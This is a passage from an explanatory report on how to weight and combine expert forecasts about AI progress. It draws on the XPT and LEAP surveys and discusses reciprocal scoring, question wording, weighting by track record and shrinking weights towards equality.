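The weight on the signal settles at the value *C* that solves (1 − *C*)*τ* = *C*²*ν*. The table uses this formula and gives the spread of forecasts around a given outcome in standard deviations of the prior.

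| Precision of private information ÷ precision of prior | Honest weight on signal | Contest weight on signal | Spread of honest forecasts | Spread of contest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 83% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 50% | 62% | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 39% | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 0.04 | 4% | 18% | 0.19 | 0.90 |

Forecasters usually have weaker private information about more distant outcomes, so longer horizons correspond to lower rows. Honest forecasters who know little stay close to the shared prior, while contestants' forecasts spread out almost as widely as the prior. The contest should therefore barely affect forecasts for next quarter but strongly affect forecasts for 2050.

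In this model, honest forecasts converge only because everyone has the same prior. If long-run beliefs differ, as they seem to among economic forecasters, honest forecasts for 2050 will spread out too. A wide spread at a distant date is therefore weak evidence that forecasters are competing in a contest.

A better test uses forecasts whose outcomes are known, because contestants overshoot. When they forecast above the prior, the outcome tends to be lower than they said. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that most studies find this pattern, notably in stock analysts' earnings forecasts, although some economists doubt its statistical significance. Laster and colleagues found support for their model in twenty years of US growth forecasts. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly differed widely from it, and how widely depended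 on their industry.

Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect and hide disagreement. Suppose employers take a forecast at face value and later compare it with the outcome to judge how good the forecaster's information was. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the forecaster then moves towards the prior, and an honest weight of 20% on that information becomes 4%. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test of reputational incentives by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, so a long horizon need not make people less honest. But the evaluators in that experiment always learned the outcome, whereas nobody judging a forecaster today will learn what happens in 2100.

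### Extreme forecasts that nobody can check

In their 2025 paper on the XPT, Karger and colleagues attribute part of the long-run disagreement to people seeking evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts only over long horizons, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk.

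This explanation doesn't require anyone to misreport their beliefs, and the overestimates are some evidence against deliberate exaggeration. The XPT paid participants for predicting others' long-range forecasts, so even someone who exaggerated their own forecasts had a reason to predict other people's accurately.

Honest differences between forecasters' models could produce the same pattern, since forecasts that assume different rates of progress diverge as the horizon lengthens. People with different models may also misjudge one another, because those who find an argument convincing tend to expect others to agree. The pattern also depends on the choice of scale. In relative terms, the XPT's AI experts were furthest from the superforecasters on the nearest date.

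Three kinds of evidence could help separate the explanations:

- **Changing who checks.** Researchers could ask two random groups the same question about 2030, telling one that they will publish names and scores in 2031 and the other that they will never score or identify anyone. If lack of accountability matters, the second group's forecasts should be more extreme. If only models matter, the groups should look alike.
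- **Asking about many dates.** Different growth rates push forecasts apart gradually. A sudden jump just after the last date that the organisers promise to score would point to accountability.
- **Recording cruxes in advance.** Forecasters who rely on a model should be able to name near-term results that would change their long-run forecast, and should change it when those results arrive.

Accuracy on short-run questions doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because under either one, people with extreme views about 2100 can make sensible forecasts about next year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

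### Company leaders and the median expert

The leaders of the largest AI companies have made some of the boldest predictions about AI with specific dates. Murphy and colleagues collected several to compare with LEAP's results.

| Leader | Date | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI is increasingly likely to surpass any single person by the end of 2025, and almost certain to surpass all people combined by 2030 |
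| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI will be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | Developers will probably reach AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Something like AGI will exist in five to ten years, possibly nearer five |

In May 2025 Amodei also said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. LEAP's median expert expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

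Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the leaders' remarks aren't directly comparable with LEAP's questions. The leaders made them in public, mostly without probabilities or precise definitions, and the researchers chose them for their boldness. AI could also surpass most people at most tasks well before companies reorganise around it, so a leader's early date for capabilities doesn't strictly contradict an expert's forecast of slow change in employment.

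The leaders do have an incentive to predict rapid progress, since expectations of it help them raise money and hire staff. But all four expect AI to advance quickly, whereas a contest for attention would push some of them to predict unusually slow progress. Their shared interest in what investors believe would explain this agreement better. So would self-selection, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start or run an AI company, and so would inside knowledge of unreleased systems.

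LEAP provides a partial test because some of its experts work in the AI industry. If these experts had inside knowledge that suggested much faster progress, or exaggerated out of loyalty, they should have forecast more progress than the others. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. This is evidence against a large effect of inside knowledge or loyalty among ordinary employees, but it is only weak evidence about a few executives who may know more and have more at stake.

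### Paying people to predict one another

The XPT used reciprocal scoring to reward forecasts about years after 2030 without waiting for the outcomes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the procedure:

1. Recruit people with strong forecasting records.
2. Divide them into two independent teams.
3. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other team.
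4. Pay more to those whose predictions are closer to that median.

People who expect the other team to research the question carefully should do best by researching it carefully too. The paper illustrates this with three forecasters who estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all guess zero, all use a figure of 100 million from a quick search, or all arrive at 500 million through serious modelling. Once they settle on one of these answers, nobody gains by switching alone. But if two of them know that the third always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

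Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group competed for accuracy prizes, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group could win only by lottery. The median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.53 with accuracy prizes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. Accuracy prizes worked slightly better than reciprocal scoring on a second measure, which used all five reported percentiles. That measure is hard to interpret because it penalises every percentile for its distance from the outcome, which favours people who report ranges that are too narrow.

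The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as accuracy prizes when the outcome is less than four weeks away. It is much weaker evidence that the method works for forecasts about 2100. The participants had to match the answers of superforecasters who were themselves competing on accuracy, so everyone had at least an indirect incentive to be accurate. In a tournament about 2100, nobody will soon be able to check either team's forecasts against the outcome.

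The method can also reward conformity. In the paper's formal model, forecasters care about both the truth and being close to the average forecast, and they report honestly. This result depends on the assumption that they share no prior. If they do share one, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, their best strategy is to lean towards it, because they expect everyone else to do so. Let *w* be the honest weight on private information, *α* the importance of the truth and *π* the importance of the prize. The weight they actually use is

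*αw* / (*α* + *π*(1 − *w*))

With *α* = *π*, an honest weight of 50% falls to 33%, and one of 20% to 11%. People who care only about the prize all report the prior. The distortion is proportionally largest when people know least, so reciprocal scoring can make a panel appear to agree more about the distant future than it does.

Private information raises a similar problem, because someone who has read an obscure article has an incentive to ignore it if they think the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. This doesn't help with secrets inside AI companies, because a larger team of outsiders isn't much more likely to discover them. Karger and colleagues also warn of laziness and of friends on opposite teams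 coordinating their answers, and suggest anonymous teams and rewards for well-argued explanations.

In the XPT, the participants with the best reciprocal scores also gave the lowest probabilities of AI disaster. They may have been better forecasters, or they may have held the most common view, which made other people's forecasts easier to predict. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues call such scores a "silver standard" and say researchers should trust them only where they measurably improve forecasts, for example of outcomes that do resolve.

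### Wording that creates or hides disagreement

LEAP's first wave described three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each, at the end of that year, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress and corrected it after titotal and another critic objected.

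An expert's forecast of how many panelists will choose "rapid" can differ widely from the probability they give to rapid progress, as an example adapted from titotal shows. Suppose an expert thinks 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will choose it if it isn't. If this expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, they expect an average of 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36% of panelists to choose it. That average is the best answer under squared-error scoring, which LEAP used. Under absolute-error scoring, the best answer would be 20%. An expert with the same expectations about the panel who answered 23% under LEAP's scoring would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

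The question also understates disagreement. Under the same assumptions, two experts who put the chance of rapid progress at 5% and 80% would answer 23.5% and 76%, so a gap of 75 points shrinks to 52.5. Some panelists probably misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress, so the published spread mixes two kinds of answer. The researchers defended the wording by saying that they can score the answers in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding a question that can be scored.

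*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) raises a separate objection to the same question. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. People who expected progress to stall would have to choose "slow", as would people who expected such robots, so the answers don't distinguish the two groups. A LEAP researcher replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, that other questions covered a wider range and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

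Surveys of AI researchers show how much wording can change a long-run forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One group forecast when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group forecast the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close. Wording may not explain the whole 69-year gap, because the occupation questions came after questions about specific jobs, and only the task questions included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

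The researchers also varied the form of the answer. Some people gave the years by which they expected the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others gave the chance after a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For the question about tasks, the forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years when people gave years, and after 34 when they gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because they didn't know which was more accurate. An analyst who pooled the answers without separating the versions would mistake the 17-year difference for disagreement between people.

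Very small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. The critical post about LEAP cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute on human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The gap in log odds is 13.6, compared with 2.1 between the XPT's experts and superforecasters on extinction from AI by 2100. Specialists who have already settled on a figure are probably less affected, but figures from surveys with different answer formats shouldn't be averaged together without checking whether the format affected the answers.

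### Checks before combining forecasts

An analyst can look for most of these faults before choosing any weights:

1. **Read the original question.** Note whether it asks for a probability, a quantity, a date or a share of other people's answers, and who will decide the outcome. Compare this with how the report describes the result.
2. **Separate the versions.** If some people saw different wording or a different answer format, compare the medians of each version before pooling them.
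3. **Test for consistency.** The chance of an event by 2050 can't be lower than the chance by 2030, and extinction can't be more likely than a catastrophe that includes it. Contradictory answers suggest that people misread the question or rushed.
4. **Look for missing options.** Check whether people who expect less change than the mildest scenario, or more than the most extreme, could say so.
5. **Find out who gets paid, for what and when.** Record whether rewards depended on the outcome, on other people's forecasts or on nothing, and whether the organisers published names. Compare the spread just before and just after the last date they promised to score.
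6. **Check for overshooting.** On resolved questions, see whether people who forecast above the panel's average tended to forecast above the outcome too, and whether those who forecast below it tended to be too low. If both are true, their distance from the average is partly noise or exaggeration.
7. **Keep public statements separate.** An executive's remark about AGI "in five to ten years" has no stated probability and often no definition, so it shouldn't go into the panel as if it were a survey answer.

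## Whether short-run accuracy should decide the weights

Once the questions pass these checks, the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each forecaster's answer. Past accuracy is the obvious basis. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, noted that the researchers expected many of the milestones within ten years, so the outcomes would be evidence of how reliable individual experts were. Several sets of AI forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. The results help in weighting forecasts for next year, but much less in weighting forecasts for 2050 or 2100.

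### The first 38 answers from the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute counts in the XPT had resolved. They concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on them. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between a median forecaster and one at the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant.

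Other differences were much larger. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant (the 3rd percentile). The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's forecast, so combining forecasts helped more than five times as much as picking the more accurate group would have. Past accuracy is a good reason to leave out people who do far worse than the rest, but it gives little reason to favour one group of careful forecasters over another.

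Individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The 2017 survey paper cites a similar result from politics, where experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation over many years. It also gives a reason for optimism about technology forecasts, since progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular. For a question about next year, an analyst should include a trend line among the forecasts. A trend is less useful for 2100, because forecasters disagree about whether it will last.

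Participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of various risks by 2100. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same range of long-run views, so weighting everyone by accuracy would barely change the panel's combined estimate of those risks. Accurate forecasters may still be better judges of 2100, but nobody can check that yet.

Luck also limits what we can learn from 38 questions. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) uses *skill* to mean strong relative performance across many questions. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's Brier score is lower by 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.09. After 38 independent questions, the better forecaster has a roughly 75% chance of being ahead.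 Raising that chance to 95% takes about 230 questions.

### Experts and superforecasters as rival models

On AI alone, the two groups did differ. Both underestimated progress, but the experts gave higher probabilities to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

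| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level Olympiad result in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | – |

The analyst can turn this into weights by treating each group as a model of the world and applying Bayes' rule. The ratio in each row, called a *likelihood ratio*, measures how much more strongly one model predicted the outcome than the other. The analyst starts with equal weights, or odds of 1 to 1, and multiplies the odds by each ratio. The four ratios multiply to about 65, so the experts' weight rises from 50% to 98%.

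The XPT's median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 12% for the AI experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. Their equally weighted average is 7.1%. Putting 98% of the weight on the experts raises it to 11.8%, so four results are enough to remove almost all of the superforecasters' influence on the long-run forecast.

The calculation is far too confident, mainly because it treats the four results as independent evidence. The same general improvement in language models raised all the scores, so anyone who underestimated it was bound to be wrong several times. If the analyst counts the four results as a single result of average strength, the ratio is 2.8 (the fourth root of 65) and the experts' weight is 74%. The correct number of independent results is somewhere between one and four, probably closer to one.

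The ratios may also be too large. Bayes' rule needs the probability each group gave to the actual result, but the percentages may be the chances of a result at least as good. If so, and if the forecasts are normal curves of equal width, chances of 21.4% and 9.3% of exceeding some score imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 at that score, not 2.3. Applying the same correction to all four rows reduces the product from 65 to about 16. If the four rows are counted as one result, the experts' weight is then 67%.

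The choice of questions matters too. On climate technology, the climate experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $3.50 from the experts and $4.50 from the superforecasters. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 and 0.32 million. In both AI and climate technology, specialists expected faster progress than generalists did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Part of the AI experts' advantage could therefore come from a general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field, which happened to be right this time.

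Accuracy in predicting benchmarks is only loosely related to accuracy about catastrophe, even when it is measured fairly. The XPT's experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about what advanced AI would do to the world, and MMLU scores are not very relevant to that. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that whatever made the experts better at predicting benchmarks also makes them better judges of catastrophe, and that otherwise the benchmarks are irrelevant. The experts' weight is then 0.25 × 74% + 0.75 × 50% = 56%.

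| How the analyst treats the four results | Experts' weight | Combined chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 50% | 7.1% |
| Counts four independent results | 98% | 11.8% |
| Counts one result of average strength | 74% | 9.4% |
| Also allows for the loose link to catastrophe | 56% | 7.7% |

The one-in-four figure is a guess, and a different guess would change the last row. But the analyst has to guess, and using 98% amounts to assuming that the link is certain.

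### A year of forecasts from people with different timelines

A second test comes from the survey of 421 people run by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, and analysed by Epoch AI. On the five benchmark questions, where higher scores are better, the mean score was −0.014 for those who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 and +0.059 for those who expected it later. This gap of 0.07 is tiny, since individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and a gap at least that large would often arise by chance (*p* = 0.39). Weights based on these scores would be almost the same for the two groups.

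The group as a whole did well on some benchmarks and less well on others.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |

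Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, but for AI companies' revenue only 58% did. The respondents were thus fairly well calibrated on benchmark scores but overconfident about revenue, and long-run forecasts are mostly about real-world outcomes like revenue.

The equal scores are weaker evidence than they look. Ninety per cent of the respondents expected machines to surpass human workers by 2040, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad result above 10%. The "later" group therefore consisted largely of people who expected the change in the 2030s, and the survey can't show how someone who expects it in 2100 would have scored. People's scores also depended on when they answered. In December 2024, during the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised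 the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. Weights based on the scores would partly reward people for answering late.

Detailed scenarios can be graded in the same way. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's measurable predictions with events and finds that progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. This figure depends on how the graders group the predictions, which is again a problem of correlated questions. They averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction separately gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%.

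*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that advance would start 32 months after publication instead of 21 and end after 51 months instead of 33, so it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the AI Futures Project puts it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Applying the grade thus delays the scenario by about two years. The grade doesn't test whether automated coding would lead to superintelligence so quickly, because no AI had fully automated coding in 2025. Sceptics reject that part of the scenario, so they could agree with every grade and still expect the advance to take decades.

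### Questions that can resolve early only as "yes"

In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's members whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The middle half of the answers ranged from 3% to 20% for 2027, 10% to 50% for 2030 and 30% to 81% for 2040.

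AI has since solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems and probably two. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians had found a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow break down (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Quanta Magazine). On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had developed with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof the next day.

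The LEAP question resolves "yes" only if there is a credible report from CMI that AI has found a solution, or that people who testify to substantial AI help have found one. For an AI-assisted solution, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and probably could not have been made without AI. If CMI makes no such report by the deadline, the answer is "no". According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, CMI described the Navier–Stokes problem on September 11 as "apparently" settled, and on November 23 it still listed both problems as "active".

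The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, so no prize for either solution can come before late 2028. That is after the 2027 deadline but before the 2030 one. Some LEAP members cited this rule as a reason to give very low probabilities for both dates. But the question's terms require only a report of a solution, so those members may have forecast a different event. An analyst should record the 2027 question as probably "yes" but not yet resolved, and check how the organisers treat it before scoring anyone.

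Suppose CMI reports a solution by the end of 2027, so all three questions resolve as "yes". One forecaster gave the upper-quartile answer for each date and another gave the lower-quartile answer. The likelihood ratios between them are 6.7 for 2027, 5 for 2030 and 2.7 for 2040. Multiplying these gives 90, but that counts one event three times, because a solution by 2027 is also a solution by 2030 and by 2040. The correct ratio is 6.7, the one for the earliest date.

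A subtler error is to score questions as they resolve. A question like "will this happen by 2040?" can resolve as "yes" on any day, but as "no" only after 2040 ends. So on every question that has resolved early, the people who expected fast progress were right.

A hypothetical panel shows how badly letting short-run accuracy decide the weights can mislead. In 2025 the panel forecasts 100 unrelated milestones, each with a deadline 15 years away. A fast forecaster gives each one a 60% chance and a slow forecaster gives each one 20%. Over the 15 years, 20 of the milestones happen, spread evenly, so the slow forecaster is exactly right. After five years, about seven have happened, and the other 93 questions are still open.

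| Brier score (lower is better) | Fast forecaster | Slow forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 years, on the 7 resolved questions | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| After 5 years, on all 100 questions, using each person's chance for the first 5 years | 0.080 | 0.062 |
| After 15 years, on all 100 questions | 0.32 | 0.16 |

On the resolved questions, the fast forecaster appears four times as accurate. The remedy, in the middle row, is to work out each person's probability that the event would happen within five years, then score all 100 questions as of that date, counting those without an event as "no". If the forecasters spread their probabilities evenly, these probabilities are 20% for the fast one and 6.7% for the slow one. The slow forecaster then scores better, as they should. This is easy with surveys that ask about several dates, as LEAP does, because they already contain a probability for each checkpoint.

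The XPT's Olympiad result has the same weakness. Participants forecast the year in which AI would win a gold medal, and the organisers could score those forecasts in 2025 only because AI had already reached gold level. Without this result, the product of the four likelihood ratios falls from 65 to 17. The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, and one of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A "yes" could come at any time and would raise the experts' weight from 50% to 90%, while a "no" can't come before 2030 and would lower it only to 48%.

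An early "yes" is still evidence, and the Riemann proof should count against any forecast that relied on AI being unable to do original mathematics. Several LEAP members relied on that, arguing that language models only recombine known techniques. Their forecasts should lose weight on questions where that belief matters, such as AI's role in scientific research, but much less on the share of taxi rides that self-driving cars provide. Not everyone who gave a high probability had a sound reason, either. Many cited a remark in January 2025 by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. The solution came from OpenAI, and later than the year and a half that Hassabis had suggested.

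General track records would not have helped here. Murphy and colleagues compared past accuracy with AI forecasts for LEAP members of the public whose accuracy in other studies was known. The less accurate people tended to give higher chances of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, which happened about a year later, so weighting by past accuracy would have lowered the forecast. They also tended to give higher forecasts for self-driving cars and AI-discovered drugs, but lower ones for AI investment and AI companions. All the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.27, so even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how people ranked.

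### Accuracy over decades

Very few forecasts are old enough to show whether short-run skill lasts. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in each subject beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster with the horizon on borders, where expertise had given no advantage in the short run.

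This is the best available argument for giving short-run accuracy some weight at long horizons. A group that is ahead on near-term questions about a subject may keep its lead for decades. But the study compared specialists with generalists, not individuals with good and bad scores. It also covered things that rarely change, for which "no change" is a strong forecast even after 25 years. AI benchmarks can go from very hard to nearly solved in two years, so advantages in forecasting them may not last as long.

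Other data on long horizons are harder to interpret. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* uses predictions from PredictionBook, a site where people record their own forecasts. It found too many confounding factors to draw a confident conclusion and does not propose a correction for long-range forecasts. Forecasts for distant dates are usually about different questions from forecasts for near dates, so a difference in accuracy may come from the questions and not from the horizon.

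Accuracy scores can also obscure how far ahead forecasts were made. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann criticise research on superforecasters for measuring foresight by accuracy alone and not fully accounting for time. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance three years ahead earns the same Brier score as someone who gives it 80% a week ahead. When a record mixes such forecasts, a person may rank high because they absorb news quickly, which doesn't help with forecasts for 2050. An analyst should therefore ask for scores by horizon and use those from the longest horizon that has enough questions.

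Few such scores exist for AI. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. When that happens, a forecaster's record on the benchmark ends, and the next one starts on a different test.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have long found that a simple average of forecasts often does as well as, or better than, an average with weights estimated from past errors. They call this the *forecast combination puzzle*, since using more information ought to help. It happens because the estimated weights contain errors of their own, which can reduce accuracy by more than better weights would improve it.

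Suppose one forecaster's errors have a variance of 1 and another's a variance of 1.5, and the errors are unrelated. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give a combined error variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, which is only 4% worse. If the analyst has to estimate the weights and is off by *e*, the combined variance becomes 0.6 + 2.5*e*². When *e* is 0.1, so that the first forecaster's estimated weight is 70% or 50%, the variance is 0.625, the same as with equal weights. In this example, the analyst needs about 23 independent resolved questions before the typical error in the estimated weight falls to 0.1.

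The resolved questions used to set the weights have to be similar to the one being forecast. An analyst combining forecasts of next year's benchmark scores may be able to find 23 such questions. There are none for growth in 2050 or a catastrophe by 2100, and the error in the weights could easily be several times larger.

Unequal weights also lose some of the benefit of having a panel. When forecasters' errors are unrelated and equally large, the benefit depends on the *effective number* of forecasters, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Three forecasters with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 count as only 2.2. That loss is worth accepting if the first forecaster really is better informed, but not if they were merely lucky. It deserves attention because the median's advantage of one standard deviation over individuals in the XPT came from having many forecasters.

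### Shrinking the weights towards equality

These results suggest using track records fully only at short horizons and moving towards equal weights as the horizon lengthens. With *n* forecasters, a person whose track record alone would earn a weight of *t* gets

weight = (1 − *s*)/*n* + *s* × *t*

where *s* is between 0 and 1. At *s* = 1 the track record decides everything, and at *s* = 0 everyone counts equally.

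Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 30%, 10% and 2%, and their track records earn them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Weighting by track record gives 0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 21.2%, and weighting equally gives 14%. With *s* = 0.25, the weights move a quarter of the way from equal weights to the track-record weights. They become 0.4, 0.325 and 0.275, and the combined forecast is 15.8%.

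The value of *s* should reflect how far a lead in short-run accuracy carries over to the date in question. If short-run scores and scores at the later date have a correlation of 0.25, someone who is one standard deviation above average now will be about a quarter of a standard deviation above average then, so *s* = 0.25 is a reasonable choice. For most AI questions nobody knows this correlation, and the analyst needs a convention. A simple one is

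*s* = *L*/(*L* + *h*)

where *h* is the horizon of the forecast and *L* is the typical horizon of the questions behind the track record. The XPT's resolved questions had horizons of up to about three years, so *L* = 3 would suit a record like that. The table applies the rule from the end of 2026 to the same three forecasts at every date, so that only the weights change.

| End of year | Horizon | *s* | Weights | Combined forecast |
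|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 year | 0.75 | 0.53, 0.31, 0.16 | 19.4% |
| 2030 | 4 years | 0.43 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 | 17.1% |
| 2035 | 9 years | 0.25 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.28 | 15.8% |
| 2050 | 24 years | 0.11 | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 14.8% |
| 2100 | 74 years | 0.04 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.32 | 14.3% |

The formula is a judgement, not an empirical finding. Its main advantage is that the analyst can set it before seeing how it affects the answer. It also gives a record on one-year questions a lot of weight in forecasts for next year and almost none in forecasts for 2100, as it should. When the XPT's 2030 questions resolve, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to examine how short-run accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years. If the two are closely related, *s* should be higher than the formula gives. The 25-year study of world politics suggests that *s* should also be higher for any subject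 on which a group has a clear and repeated short-run lead.

Equal weights at long horizons give careless answers as much influence as careful ones unless the analyst screens people first. The analyst can exclude those whose short-run scores are far below the rest, as the public's were in the XPT, or who contradict themselves, and then apply the formula to those who remain. The analyst should apply the same standard to everyone and ignore what people forecast for 2100. Otherwise, the analyst could choose the answer by choosing whom to exclude.

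The analyst also has to decide whether to give equal weight to each person or to each group. The XPT's AI results came from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Equal weight per person gives the superforecasters about three-quarters of the total, while equal weight per group gives them half. Combining the two groups' median forecasts for AI catastrophe by 2100 gives about 4.6% with equal weight per person and 7.1% with equal weight per group. Neither weighting is based on accuracy. Equal weight per person suits a panel whose members reach their views independently. If the members of each group mostly share one model of how AI will affect the world, extra people add little information, and equal weight per group is better because it keeps the forecast from depending on how many people from each group happened to enrol.

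## Choosing what to average

After setting the weights, the analyst still has to choose whether to average probabilities, log odds, percentiles or yearly rates. The same forecasts and weights give different combined numbers under each method. For forecasts about 2100, the choice of method can affect the result more than any reasonable change in the weights.

### Four ways to combine forecasts

Suppose forecaster *i* gives an event the probability *p*ᵢ and has weight *w*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The *linear pool* is the weighted average of the probabilities:

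*p* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces the linear pool back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone. The linear pool is exactly right when one forecaster has the correct model of the world and each weight *w*ᵢ is the probability that forecaster *i* is the one who has it.

The *logarithmic pool* is the weighted average of the log odds, which the analyst then turns back into a probability:

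ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = Σ *w*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ))

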